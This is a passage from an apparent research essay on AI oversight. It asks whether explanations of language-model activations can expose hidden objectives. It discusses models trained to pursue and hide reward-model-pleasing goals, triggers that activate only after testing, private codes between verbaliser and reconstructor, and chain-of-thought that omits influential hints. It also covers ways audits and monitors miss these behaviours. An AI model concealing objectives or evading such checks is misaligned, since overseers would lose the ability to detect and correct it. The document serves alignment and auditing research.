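A trained reconstructor may do worse than the best possible one, so the measured FVE may understate what the text contains. Even with the best reconstructor, FVE would score only one decision, which no overseer faces. It also doesn't measure the activation's length, because step 1 discards it. If benign models and models with a hidden objective differed only in that length, an explanation could have an FVE of 1 and still be useless for telling them apart.

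The reward can also miss information within the scaled activation. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, prove that the best achievable reconstruction error depends only on the average of the activations that fit a description. Suppose an activation points left, right, up or down with equal probability. A verbaliser that writes "horizontal" or "vertical" rules out half the possibilities. But left and right average to zero, as do up and down, so the text earns no more reward than an empty description. If horizontal activations came only from models with a hidden objective and vertical ones only from benign models, the text would still be complete for the overseer's question.

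Lek and colleagues' alternative, Flow-NLA, rewards the verbaliser for text that helps predict the whole distribution of possible activations. This brings the objective closer to log loss, which does improve when the text rules out half of the possibilities. In three open models, Flow-NLA kept most of the gains in useful information and slowed the growth of unsupported claims.

### Tests for hidden codes

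A verbaliser and a reconstructor trained together could develop a private code, such as odd word choices that only the reconstructor can decode. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by rewriting the descriptions. Paraphrasing them, shuffling their passages or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. Shortening them to two or three sentences lowered it substantially, but shortening also removes ordinary information. They concluded there was little evidence of hidden codes.

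Rewriting is a good test for codes that depend on style or word order. It is a weaker test for codes that use false statements, because a paraphrase or translation preserves the statements. For example, the code word "Paris" from the earlier example would still be "Paris" in French.

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* found codes of this kind in small autoencoders trained on artificial stories and market scenes whose true content was known exactly. In all five standard runs, the reconstruction came to depend on some false statements. Replacing the reconstructor with one trained without seeing the first pair's texts revealed the codes. In the coded parts of the text, the share of statements that affected the reconstruction fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23, while true statements kept their effect. Swapping reconstructors is a stronger test than paraphrasing, although the evidence for codes comes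 only from artificial data.

### False claims and omissions

Text descriptions also contain false claims that are not codes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the theme of a passage were more often correct than claims about names or quotations. Claims that recurred at several positions in the text were more likely to be true. Deleting true claims damaged the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training.

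Lek and colleagues trained autoencoders for three open models and found a less favourable trend. As the FVE rose, an index that combines unsupported claims with writing defects rose too, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.96. They also examined explanations from four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models. A judge model rated 76% to 93% of the claims as contradicted or unsupported by the source text. In an example from one of their own autoencoders, the source gives a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, while the explanation gives three wrong names.

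The judge compared each claim with the source text, so these percentages are not rates of false statements about the activation. An unsupported claim about what the model expects next could be right. Still, the percentages are high enough that an overseer should not rely on any single detail.

The same descriptions were informative. A second judge, which saw only the description, picked the true continuation of the text out of ten candidates 97% to 99% of the time. It also correctly answered 79% to 86% of classification questions about properties such as topic and grammar.

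*Train the Model, Not the Reader* helps explain how descriptions can be both informative and unreliable. It changed 1,517 specific claims, one at a time, in descriptions from a released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B. Only about 2% of the changes clearly affected the reconstruction, though this is a lower bound because the test often misses claims that matter. But the reconstruction changed little when the text was paraphrased and failed when the content words were hidden, so it seems to depend mainly on the gist. Many of the details were probably never in the activation, in which case the verbaliser invented them.

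Zhang and Turner independently tested how much the explanations depend on the warm start. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), they varied only the warm-start summaries for an autoencoder trained on Qwen2.5-7B. Lek and colleagues report that different summaries led to similar reconstruction accuracy but explanations that differed in plausibility. With normal summaries, the claims became less plausible as training went on. Two autoencoders with nearly the same FVE can therefore give an overseer explanations of very different reliability.

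Similar doubts apply to a test by Chalnev, who independently developed a closely related method. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* reports that Chalnev's explanations identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. But linear probes classified the same activations better than the method did. Picking one item out of 1,000 takes only about ten bits of information, and the text's topic may supply most of them.

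Šekrst and Geld go further and warn that a regulator might treat a statement's absence from an explanation as exoneration. The regulator would then be misled by an omission, which is a separate failure from a false claim. The running case with its original losses (1 for a miss and 0.2 for a false alarm) shows the difference. An ideal reader knows how the explanations are produced, while a literal reader holds a model exactly when the text reports a flag.

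| Explanation | Deficiency | Expected loss, ideal reader | Expected loss, literal reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports the flag correctly | 0 | 0.028 | 0.028 |
| Always reports the opposite of the flag | 0 | 0.028 | 0.252 |
| Reports every flag, and invents one for a third of the unflagged models | 0.2 | 0.079 | 0.079 |
| Correctly describes the topic of the prompts and nothing else | 0.4 | 0.100 | 0.100 |

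The second explanation omits nothing, but it is always false, so a reader who takes it literally would do better with no explanation. The last is always true but omits everything that matters. In the third, the false claims destroy information because no reader can distinguish an invented flag from a real one. An invented surname would not destroy any information relevant to this decision. Deficiency therefore measures false claims only to the extent that they hide true ones, and an overseer who reads explanations literally needs a separate check on whether they are true.

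### Why FVE does not bound deficiency

In a larger version of the earlier example, an activation consists of 1,000 independent numbers, each with a variance of 1, and only one of them reveals a hidden objective. That number is +1 if the model has a hidden objective and −1 if it is benign, and half of the activations come from each kind of model. The number carries 0.1% of the total variance.

| What the explanation gives | FVE | Deficiency for the hidden objective |
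|---|---|---|
| The 999 irrelevant numbers | 0.999 | 0.5 |
| The revealing number and 599 others | 0.6 | 0 |

The explanation with the higher FVE has the largest possible deficiency for two states, while the one with an FVE of 0.6 is complete for this question. An FVE of 0.6 to 0.8, the range for the text descriptions, is therefore compatible with losing all of the information the overseer needs or none of it.

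An FVE can bound deficiency if researchers add random noise to the activations before comparing them. Let V be the total variance of the activation, β the standard deviation of the noise, and the input the state. The average squared distance between original and rebuilt activations is (1 − FVE)V, and the earlier formula for noisy activations then gives

weighted deficiency ≤ √((1 − FVE)V) / (β√(2π)).

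In the example, with β = 1, an FVE of 0.999 guarantees only that the weighted deficiency is at most 0.40. Lowering the bound to 0.05 requires an FVE of about 0.99998. At an FVE of 0.6, the bound is above 1, so it is uninformative.

The FVE also depends on the mixture of activations. If only one activation in 1,000 came from a model with a hidden objective, the number that reveals the objective would hardly vary, and the explanation that omits it would have an FVE of 0.999996. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compute the FVE on activations from a single model. A number that marks the whole model as having a hidden objective would be the same in every one of those activations and add nothing to the variance, so an explanation could omit it and still have an FVE of exactly 1.

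## Can an explanation predict behaviour and still miss a hidden objective?

An explanation can reproduce a model's activations almost perfectly and still leave out the one number that reveals a hidden objective. An overseer might therefore ask instead that the explanation predict the model's outputs, on a stated set of inputs, as accurately as the model's internals do. This property, called predictive sufficiency, is reasonable to want because a hidden objective does harm only through what the model eventually outputs.

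An explanation can predict behaviour and still miss a hidden objective. The objective's trigger may be too rare to affect an average score, or the test inputs may not distinguish a benign model from a bad one. If the score depends on a reconstructor, the reconstructor may also supply what the explanation omits.

### Rare triggers disappear in averages

Suppose a model behaves as its explanation predicts except on one input in a million, where a trigger makes it do something harmful. Let the state be the input and the signal to imitate be the output. A reader who always predicts the ordinary output is wrong on one input in a million, so the weighted deficiency is at most 0.000001.

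The ordinary deficiency uses the worst input instead. If the explanation is the same with and without the trigger, and the model has one ordinary output and one harmful one, the reader can only guess between them, so the deficiency is ½. If the trigger also carries an instruction that selects one of 999 harmful outputs, the reader has to guess among 1,000 outputs, and the deficiency is 0.999. A reader who trusts the explanation and predicts the ordinary output is wrong every time the trigger appears.

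Testing the model on random inputs, like taking the average, can fail to reveal a rare trigger. If one input in a million contains the trigger, the probability that n independent random inputs all lack it is (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ.

| Test inputs | Probability of missing the trigger |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | 90% |
| 1 million | 37% |
| 3 million | 5% |
| 10 million | 0.005% |

If people use the model a billion times, they will encounter the trigger about 1,000 times. After n tests without a failure, an overseer can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/n. With 100,000 tests, this still allows up to about 30,000 failures in a billion uses.

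Whether a weighted deficiency of 0.000001 is small depends on the stakes. If each harmful output costs $50 million, the average cost is $50 per use, which is probably more than most uses are worth.

These figures assume that the test inputs resemble the inputs the model will receive later. Someone who knows the trigger can enter it whenever they like. If the trigger is a sign that testing is over, it never appears in a test, so no number of test inputs will reveal it.

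### Different models can pass the same tests

A model that acts on its hidden objective only after testing can give the same outputs as a benign model on every test input. An explanation based only on those outputs is then the same for both models. If the state is the input, the explanation's deficiency relative to the outputs can be 0, even in the worst case. But if the two models are equally likely, an overseer who has to tell them apart using only this explanation will be wrong half the time.

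Now suppose a test that reads the internals has a 2% error rate on either model, so it flags 98% of models with a hidden objective and 2% of benign ones. The best imitation of this test using only the explanation flags half of each. The explanation's deficiency relative to the internals is therefore 0.48. The overseer's error rate rises by the same amount, from 2% to 50%, when they use the explanation instead of the internals.

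Testing more inputs of the same kind doesn't help here, and neither does replacing the average score with a worst-case one. The overseer needs either an input on which the outputs differ or evidence from inside the model.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* shows when activations can provide such evidence. An ideal reader who knows a model's parameters and the text it has read can compute its activations, so seeing them tells this reader nothing new. A reader who doesn't know the parameters may learn something about them from the activations, such as a tendency the model acquired in fine-tuning. Real overseers are closer to the second reader, because even if they have the parameters, they cannot work out what those parameters imply.

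Activations may not help, because they may also be identical if the parts of the network that differ between the two models are inactive on the test inputs.

### A reconstructor can supply what the text omits

Natural language autoencoders have a further problem, because their score depends on a reconstructor as well as on the text. Suppose one number in the activation is 1 when a model with a hidden objective is asked a medical question. The number is 0 when that model is asked anything else, and always 0 in a benign model. The autoencoder describes a medical question as "a question about a rash" for both models.

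If each model has its own reconstructor, both can get a perfect score. One reconstructor learns to put a 1 in the right place whenever the text mentions a medical topic, and the other learns to put a 0 there. An overseer who reads the text can't tell the models apart, but one who sees the number on a medical question always can. The text therefore has a deficiency of ½.

Blackwell's definition excludes such a pair because the kernel must not depend on the state, and a single reconstructor would be wrong for at least one of the models. Researchers could therefore test for this problem by training one reconstructor on several versions of a model, with and without planted objectives, and checking its errors on each version separately. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that their autoencoders transfer well between fine-tuned versions of a model, which is some reason to think a shared reconstructor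 would work, although they did not study this transfer carefully.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* proves that reconstruction scores stay the same if someone consistently swaps the describing model's texts, so that each text stands for a different activation, and changes the reconstructor to undo the swap. A person who reads the swapped texts literally may then believe false claims, so no reconstruction score can guarantee that a human reader learns the truth. An ideal reader could decode the swapped texts, but could not recover a secret that only the reconstructor supplies.

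When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a natural language autoencoder to audit a deliberately misaligned model, they initialized both parts of the autoencoder from that model. They noted that the initial weights contained implicit knowledge of the model's unusual training documents. The reconstructor could therefore have contained information about the hidden objective from the start. Starting from a different model would not fully solve the problem, because the reconstructor trains on the audited model's activations and could learn the same associations from them.

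Fraser-Taliente and colleagues see the shared origin as an advantage because they think training the autoencoder elicits latent knowledge from the audited model, including knowledge that isn't in the autoencoder's training data. This is compatible with the objection above. A describing model that encodes the secret may be better able to put it into words, but it gets less reward for doing so if the reconstructor encodes the secret too. We can't tell from theory alone which effect is stronger.

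The shared origin also makes it harder to tell where a claim in a description comes from. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that descriptions often reflect the describing model's knowledge rather than the target model's. It also found that strong results on a common test of such methods are possible without access to the target's internals.

If the describing model is a copy of the target, its description can leak a secret from its own weights. The leak is still useful to an overseer because those weights came from the target, but it is not evidence that the activation being described represented the secret. A description can therefore contain more information about the target than the activation does. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* overlooks this when it assumes that a description depends on the target only through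 the activation.

An overseer could avoid relying on the reconstructor by training the target model differently. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* adds an objective to the target's training so that a simple probe can always recover chosen facts from its activations. In a test, an adversary edited explanations to contain lies while keeping the reconstruction score high, and removed about 87% of the penalty the score would otherwise have imposed. A new probe still ranked true claims above the lies 95% of the time, compared with 51% for a model without the extra training. The method requires someone to choose the facts in advance, which is difficult if nobody suspects the hidden objective.

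### Auditing a model with a known objective

In 2025 Marks and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked teams of people to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams succeeded. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a variant of this model, based on Claude Haiku 3.5, for their own audit.

The model's objective is to do whatever it believes is favoured by reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The first stage of training included synthetic documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. Some are harmless, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes, but others could cause harm, such as an aversion to recommending that people see a doctor. The second stage taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to hide that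 it was doing so.

An explanation that listed the 47 habits would predict most of the model's odd behaviour without identifying the objective. It would not show that the model might also act on the other five preferences, or on new ones it learned about later.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave the audit to an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had no knowledge of the original game. The agent could talk to the model, and in different runs it could also use a natural language autoencoder, a sparse autoencoder or a search tool for the training data. Both autoencoders were trained only on generic text that did not mention the Oxford study. The agent won a run if its report established that the model knew its habits exploited documented biases of reward models.

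Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary of the research, reports that without access to the training data, agents with the natural language autoencoder won 12% to 15% of the time. Agents without the autoencoder won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent provoked one of the odd habits, such as adding chocolate to a recipe, and then found descriptions that labelled it a known reward model bias. Some descriptions mentioned the Oxford study even when the prompt was unrelated to it.

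This is evidence that the text sometimes mentions a secret even when the reconstructor already has that information. This may be because the relevant concept is active at only some positions, so mentioning it still improves the reconstruction. The mentions were most common at the marker that opens the assistant's turn.

The sparse autoencoder did not reliably help in any combination of tools. It had features for individual habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but not for the idea of reward model bias. In earlier work by Bricken and colleagues, agents succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same documents as the model, and failed with one that was not. A list of features may therefore omit an objective because the objective was too rare in the data used to learn the features.

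The natural language autoencoder, by contrast, helped agents find the objective but did not significantly increase the number of odd habits they found. In this experiment at least, finding the objective and predicting the behaviour were separate tasks, and a tool could help with one but not the other.

The results also depended on the layer. The successful autoencoder read a layer just before the middle of the network. Autoencoders trained on a layer two thirds of the way through often described individual biases but never mentioned reward models. An overseer who read only these later-layer descriptions would have had an informative account of the behaviour but no sign of its cause.

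Agents that could search only the first-stage training documents did better than agents that could search all the training data, because the latter mostly looked in the second stage. Agents restricted to the first stage often found the Oxford study almost immediately, and the natural language autoencoder did not help them further. How much an explanation adds therefore depends on what other evidence the overseer has.

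Suppose an audit finds a hidden objective 15% of the time when there is one and never raises a false alarm, which is probably optimistic. If 10% of models have a hidden objective, an audit that finds nothing lowers the probability that a model has one only to 8.6%. Relative to a signal that always reveals whether a model has a hidden objective, the audit has a deficiency of 0.46, compared with 0.5 for a signal that carries no information.

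If runs are independent, repeating the audit ten times would find the objective at least once about 80% of the time. But the overseer would have to recognise the correct report among the others, and the win rate comes from a single model. Another model's objective might be easier to find or might never appear in the descriptions.

### Audits of many planted behaviours

Sheshadri and colleagues tested auditing tools on a wider range of models. They trained Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. They used two methods to implant each behaviour and two to train the model not to admit to it, which gave 56 models. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour.

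With ordinary conversation alone, one of the guesses was right in 35.5% of runs. The best tools used a second language model to write many varied prompts, without reading the model's internals, and the most successful of them raised the rate to 58.0%. Tools that read or altered activations raised the average rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had received the weaker training against confession. They lowered it by nearly four percentage points on models with the stronger training against confession.

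One of the behaviours has something like a rare trigger. The model gives only positive feedback to people who say they are researchers at Anthropic and treats everyone else normally. Conversation alone rarely revealed this, and none of the tools that used activations helped. A tool that made the model write messages from imaginary users worked better. Some of these users claimed to work at Anthropic, which led the agent to test how the model treated such people. With this tool, the agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. A search that draws on the model's own training can therefore find a trigger that random testing would miss.

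Sheshadri and colleagues also found that useful evidence often failed to improve the agent's guesses. One model hardcodes the expected test results when it cannot solve a programming problem. Features from a sparse autoencoder pointed to the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent then asked generic questions about puzzles and coding. The Bayes risk with those features may have been low while the agent's actual loss remained high.

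**Activation oracles**, another way to read activations, are language models trained to answer questions about activations inserted into their prompts. In its post on the method, Anthropic reports that oracles matched or beat the best earlier technique on three of four auditing tasks. One task was to discover a secret word that a model would hint at but never state. Researchers took the activations at the marker for the assistant's turn and asked the oracle what the word was.

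These oracles were trained only on the original model, before it learned the secret, so their weights could not have contained the answer. The objection about shared knowledge does not apply. Their success is better evidence that the activations held the secret than a similar success by a copy of the secretive model would be.

Oracles are also limited to the questions that someone thinks to ask, and they may draw conclusions that the target model has not drawn. For example, the target may represent several facts about a user without inferring that the user is Irish, while the oracle combines those facts and reports that the target believes the user is Irish. An overseer who wants to know what the target could infer may accept this report, but it would be misleading as evidence of what the target believes.

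*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) looks for hidden objectives in the part of a model's activations that an explanation leaves out. It first describes the activations with a dictionary of features shared between models, then searches the remainder for new features. It tests this on models with small add-ons that make them promote an invented dessert brand, advocate Ptolemy's theory of epicycles or insert praise for the Flying Spaghetti Monster.

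The highest-ranked feature in the remainder was related to the planted objective. In the comparison on one family of models, the best objective-related feature from a sparse autoencoder trained separately for the target ranked 12th. Suppressing the relevant features eliminated the planted behaviour, while matched controls had no effect.

However, these activations came from complete transcripts in which the model was already promoting its objective. The experiment therefore supports searching the remainder after a model has misbehaved, but gives less evidence that the method would find an objective the model had not yet acted on.

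### Predicting behaviour without the model's help

Zhong and colleagues built the Pando benchmark to test whether interpretability tools help when a model gives misleading reasons for its decisions. They fine-tuned 720 copies of a small language model, Gemma-2-2B, each to follow a randomly chosen rule. Each input has ten labelled fields, and the rule uses one to four of them to decide between yes and no. In one scenario, the model decides whether to violate a safety policy, and its rule might depend on the level of oversight and whether anyone is keeping logs.

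Some models were trained to give their true reasons, some to give no reasons, and some to cite a false rule based on entirely different fields. An agent saw ten inputs with a model's answers and had to predict the model's answers to other inputs. Depending on the run, it also received the model's stated reasons or the output of one interpretability tool.

| What the agent saw besides the ten answers | True reasons | No reasons | False reasons |
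|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's stated reasons | 81.8% | 76.4% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.4% | 79.7% | 78.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 72.0% | 74.9% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 70.7% | 73.3% | 75.5% |

The figures are the share of correct predictions, with 90% confidence intervals of about two percentage points either way. Stated reasons helped most when they were true and slightly reduced accuracy when they were false. Relevance patching, which uses gradients to estimate how much each field affects the decision, was the best tool when the reasons were false or absent. Sparse autoencoder features and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit.

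In the third condition, an explanation can fit every observed output of a model and still be wrong. When the model answers yes, its reason also supports yes, so that input cannot reveal that the rule is false. The error appears only on inputs where the false rule and the true rule give different answers.

Zhong and colleagues also examined why most of the tools failed. Scores from relevance patching depended mainly on whether a field was part of the rule, while scores from many of the other tools depended more on which field it was, whether or not the model used it. This matches the earlier distinction between what a model encodes and what it uses.

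The gains were modest even with the best tool. For rules that used four fields, every method was right 57% to 61% of the time. An automated research agent tried 78 variants over about 25 hours and improved on relevance patching by only one or two percentage points. These are simple rules in a small model, so we can't tell from this benchmark how the tools would perform on a complex objective in a large one. But most of them fail even here, so an overseer should take very little reassurance when these tools find nothing.

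### Tools that find objectives may not predict behaviour

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, studied behaviours that nobody had planted. They ran models on real user prompts, looked for unexpected responses, and edited the prompts to find the causes. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 responses. When they renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the error in only 1 of 30.

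They then asked a second language model to predict whether such an edit would change the behaviour. They gave it the transcript and let it make up to five calls to one of three tools: an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder. None of the tools made its predictions better than they were with the transcript alone. This held for two target models, for predictors from three companies, and after an overnight search for better prompts and settings.

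The tools usually mentioned both the prompt feature and the behaviour, but not the connection between them. The natural language autoencoder explicitly stated the causal link for only 0.6% of the claims whose edit changed the behaviour.

All three kinds of tool had helped in earlier audits, so Karvonen and colleagues tried to explain the difference. A planted objective often shows up as a concept that appears nowhere in the prompt, such as a secret word or a reward model, so an auditor can find it by looking for concepts that seem out of place. The cause of natural behaviour is usually something in the prompt, so the relevant concept does not stand out.

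A serious objection to generalising from the audits is that fine-tuning on a narrow behaviour may leave a trace that is unusually easy to find, as Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge. An objective that developed gradually during ordinary training might be harder to find, and the success rates on planted objectives would then be too optimistic.

Karvonen and colleagues also question how much the tools help to generate hypotheses. In one case study by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. Descriptions of its activations suggested that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker, which led the researchers to training data that wrongly paired translated prompts with untranslated answers. According to Karvonen and colleagues, Claude Opus could guess the cause in this and three other case studies from a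 description of the behaviour alone.

The objection is weaker for the auditing game, where agents without the descriptions rarely found the objective. But it does suggest that an audit should compare its tools with a strong language model that sees only the behaviour. Otherwise the overseer may credit the explanation with information that was already available in the behaviour.

### Reasoning that omits a cue

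Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This chain of thought is also an explanation in the sense used here, because an overseer may read it instead of examining the model's internals. It usually predicts the answer very well because it leads up to the answer, but it can leave out something that caused the answer.

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) asked models multiple-choice questions, then asked again with a hint towards a different answer, such as a statement that a Stanford professor favoured it. When a model switched to the suggested answer, its reasoning did not mention the hint in at least 80% of cases, for every model, dataset and type of hint tested.

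Suppose a model would normally answer A but chooses B because of a hint, and its reasoning gives only plausible facts in favour of B. A reader of that reasoning can predict B perfectly. Without the hint, the model would answer A, but the reader would still expect B. The reasoning is therefore complete if the state is only the model's answer to the question as asked, but not if the state also includes its answer without the hint.

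Zaman and Srivastava argue that such reasoning may be incomplete without being unfaithful. A short text cannot list every influence on a distributed computation, and what it includes may still have contributed to the answer. In many settings, replacing the reasoning with an ellipsis changed the answer in more than 20% of cases where the reasoning did not mention the hint. They also found that reasoning could transmit part of a hint's effect without mentioning the hint.

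If a model's written reasoning omits a hint only because the text is selective, other samples of its reasoning might include it. The probability that at least one of 16 samples mentioned the professor hint was close to 0.9 for one model but below 0.5 for the other two. Taking more samples made little difference for hints hidden in metadata or visual marks.

The higher figure is less reassuring than it sounds. If each sample had the same 13% chance of mentioning the hint, 16 samples would include at least one mention about 90% of the time, but an overseer who reads only one sample would usually miss it. Sampling also seems to work worst for hints the model isn't inclined to acknowledge, and the model probably wouldn't be inclined to acknowledge a hidden objective either. Distinguishing incomplete from unfaithful reasoning is useful for understanding models, but the overseer's loss is the same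 in both cases if the omitted cause was the one that mattered.

Descriptions of activations could in principle fill this gap. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* tested such descriptions on two tasks, with Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B as the target models. In the first task, a language model judge had to pick the true account of a conversation from a set that also contained eight slightly altered versions. The score measured how much the evidence improved the judge's ranking, on a scale from 0% (no better than mismatched evidence) to 100% (a perfect ranking). The judge scored 92% to 100% when given the conversation itself, but only 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma when given the descriptions.

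The second task was to determine whether a hint had caused a model's answer. The models answered without writing out any reasoning, and a second run without the hint showed whether it had changed the answer. A linear probe could detect the hint's influence in the activations. The descriptions never mentioned the hint, and language models that read them recovered little information about its influence. Language models did no better when they read text from an activation oracle.

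Bazzani and Mossing suggested that activations might carry little information about such counterfactuals. The probe's success shows that at least some activations do carry this information, although the models and the form of the hint were different. Better descriptions could therefore help with this task. An ideal reader might find traces of the hint in wording that these judges overlooked, so the result doesn't prove that the descriptions had lost the information. But an overseer who has to rely on similar readers is in much the same position as if they had.

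## How could an overseer use a deficiency estimate?

An overseer can use an upper bound on the deficiency to calculate the most they could save by inspecting the model's internals, then compare that amount with the price of an inspection. In the earlier example, the best and worst results of a release decision differ by $50 million, so if the deficiency is at most 0.02, relying on the explanation adds at most $1 million to the expected cost. If a direct inspection costs $200,000, this bound doesn't show whether the inspection is worth its price, because it could save anything from nothing to $1 million.

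If an inspection costs c and the losses have a range of B, an overseer who knows only the deficiency can be certain that the explanation is the cheaper choice only when

δ(Z→H) ≤ c / B.

Here the threshold is $200,000 / $50 million = 0.004. If the deficiency is above this threshold, the explanation may still be cheaper, because the bound is for the worst possible decision and prior.

The bound can be loose, as in the original running case. On the same scale, approving a model with a hidden objective costs $50 million and holding a benign one costs $10 million. The explanation that passes on half of the alarms has a deficiency of 4/15, which bounds the extra cost at $13.3 million. The weighted deficiency, which uses the overseer's prior of 10%, lowers the bound to $2.1 million. The actual extra cost is $1.8 million, so the inspection is well worth its price.

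The overseer can do slightly better by reading the explanation first. Every flag in this explanation comes from a flag in the internals, so inspecting a flagged model would reveal nothing new.

| What the overseer does | Expected cost of errors, per model | Inspection, per model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads only the explanation | $3.20 million | none | $3.20 million |
| Inspects every model | $1.40 million | $0.20 million | $1.60 million |
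| Inspects only the models that the explanation doesn't flag | $1.40 million | $0.18 million | $1.58 million |

The threshold falls if one explanation is used for several decisions. Wang adds the decisions' payoffs together and treats them as a single decision. If the overseer will also use the explanation for a retraining decision with a range of $30 million, the total range is $80 million. A single inspection would inform both decisions, so the threshold falls to 0.0025.

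A stated prior can also reverse the recommendation. If one model in 1,000 has a hidden objective, even a blank page has a weighted deficiency of only 0.0008, which allows an extra cost of up to $40,000. An overseer who trusts that prior should not pay $200,000 for an inspection. If the overseer doubts the prior, they should use the blank page's ordinary deficiency of 0.4, which allows an extra cost of up to $20 million.

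### When the internals are uninformative

The deficiency compares the explanation with the internals, not with the truth. In money, the guarantee of the randomisation theorem is

expected cost with Z ≤ expected cost with H + δ(Z→H) × B.

In the running case, even a complete explanation would leave an expected cost of $1.4 million per model, because an overseer with full access to the internals would still miss some hidden objectives and raise some false alarms.

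If the internals carry no information about the state, every explanation has a deficiency of 0, as in the case of the two models with identical activations. Suppose the two kinds of model are equally common and either error costs $50 million. The overseer's expected cost is then $25 million with the explanation, with the internals or with neither. The inspection would waste money, but the release would still be very risky.

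To detect this problem, researchers can estimate an upper limit on the Bayes risk achievable with access to the internals. They first fix a rule for reading the internals, then apply it to models whose state they know. The rule's average loss plus a margin for sampling error is the upper limit.

### What a published estimate has to state

Hullman argues in *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory* that even a concrete task, such as checking a model for toxic training data, is ambiguous until researchers specify the states, actions, signal, scoring rule and the probabilities that connect them. A deficiency estimate is ambiguous in the same way, and an overseer needs to know seven things to use it.

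| Item | Example | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| State | Whether the model has one of 20 listed objectives | Assuming that the estimate covers unlisted objectives |
| Prior or worst case | Worst case, and also a prior of 10% | Taking a low score for a good explanation when the bad state is merely rare |
| Class of losses | All losses between 0 and 1 | Using the explanation for a decision outside the class |
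| Both signals | Z: a text description of one layer. H: a flag from a probe on that layer | Treating a result about one flag as a result about all the internals |
| Kernel class | One reconstructor, fixed before the test and used for every state | Crediting the text with a secret that the reconstructor supplies |
| Test inputs | 10,000 prompts drawn at random from last month's use | Applying the result to different prompts or models |
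| Statistical error | A 95% upper limit, with the number of independent models and prompts | Treating many prompts to one model as evidence about many models |

A single kernel gives an upper bound on the deficiency, but showing that an explanation is incomplete requires ruling out every kernel, or at least every kernel the overseer could run.

When the state concerns a whole population of models, the test inputs include the models as well as the prompts. Sheshadri and colleagues found that how a model is trained to have a hidden behaviour strongly affects how easy the model is to audit. Averaged over their tools, agents found the behaviour in 51.3% of runs on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest. They warn that a benchmark built from one type of training can create false confidence in tools that fail on harder models. A deficiency estimated on only one type can create the same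 false confidence in an explanation.

### What 10,000 clean tests establish

An overseer can test a kernel by using it to rebuild the flag from the explanation and comparing the result with the real flag for the same model and prompt, counting any disagreement as a failure. If n independent tests produce no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n, as used earlier for rare triggers. This is the failure rate p at which all n tests would succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Zero failures in 10,000 tests therefore give an upper limit of about 0.0003.

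The total variation between the rebuilt and real flags is at most the rate at which they disagree. So if the state is the input, the weighted deficiency relative to the flag is also at most 0.0003, with 95% confidence, for inputs like those tested.

This paired test needs far fewer samples than counting flags in separate samples. To show that the deficiency is at most 0.004 in each of two states, researchers need about 920 clean paired tests per state. With separate samples, they would need more than 230,000 real readings and as many imitated ones per state. However, pairing can set the limit higher than the true deficiency. For example, if an explanation flips a quarter of the flags from the 0.9/0.1 internals, the paired test measures 25% disagreement, but the deficiency is only 0.2.

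Even 920 tests are a lot if each needs a different model with a hidden objective. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models. If a kernel made no errors on 56 independent models, the upper limit for models with a hidden objective would be about 0.05, or $2.6 million at the stakes used here. Their models share only 14 behaviours, so they provide less evidence than independent ones would.

Ray and Thakkar (2026), in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, calculate that certifying a failure rate of one in a billion by random testing would take about three billion runs without a failure. If a proof covers everything except a region that contains one input in 1,000, testing only that region takes about three million. Their calculation assumes that the distribution of inputs in use is known exactly. If 1% of real inputs, possibly including a rare trigger, are unlike the tested ones, then even after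 10,000 tests without a failure the overseer can guarantee only that the failure rate is below about 1.03%.

The limit of 3/n also depends on researchers fixing the number of tests in advance. Suppose a developer repairs the system after each failure and restarts the count, but the repairs don't work and the true failure rate stays at 0.0003. Each attempt has a 5% chance of reaching 10,000 clean tests, so the chance of at least one clean run in 20 attempts is 64%.

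Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, provide a limit that remains valid however often a developer checks it. Their target is the probability that the next output contains a kind of failure that has not appeared before. For each candidate value u of this probability, they track an imaginary bet that new kinds of failure are rarer than u. After each test they multiply the stake by

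1 + λ(u − N),

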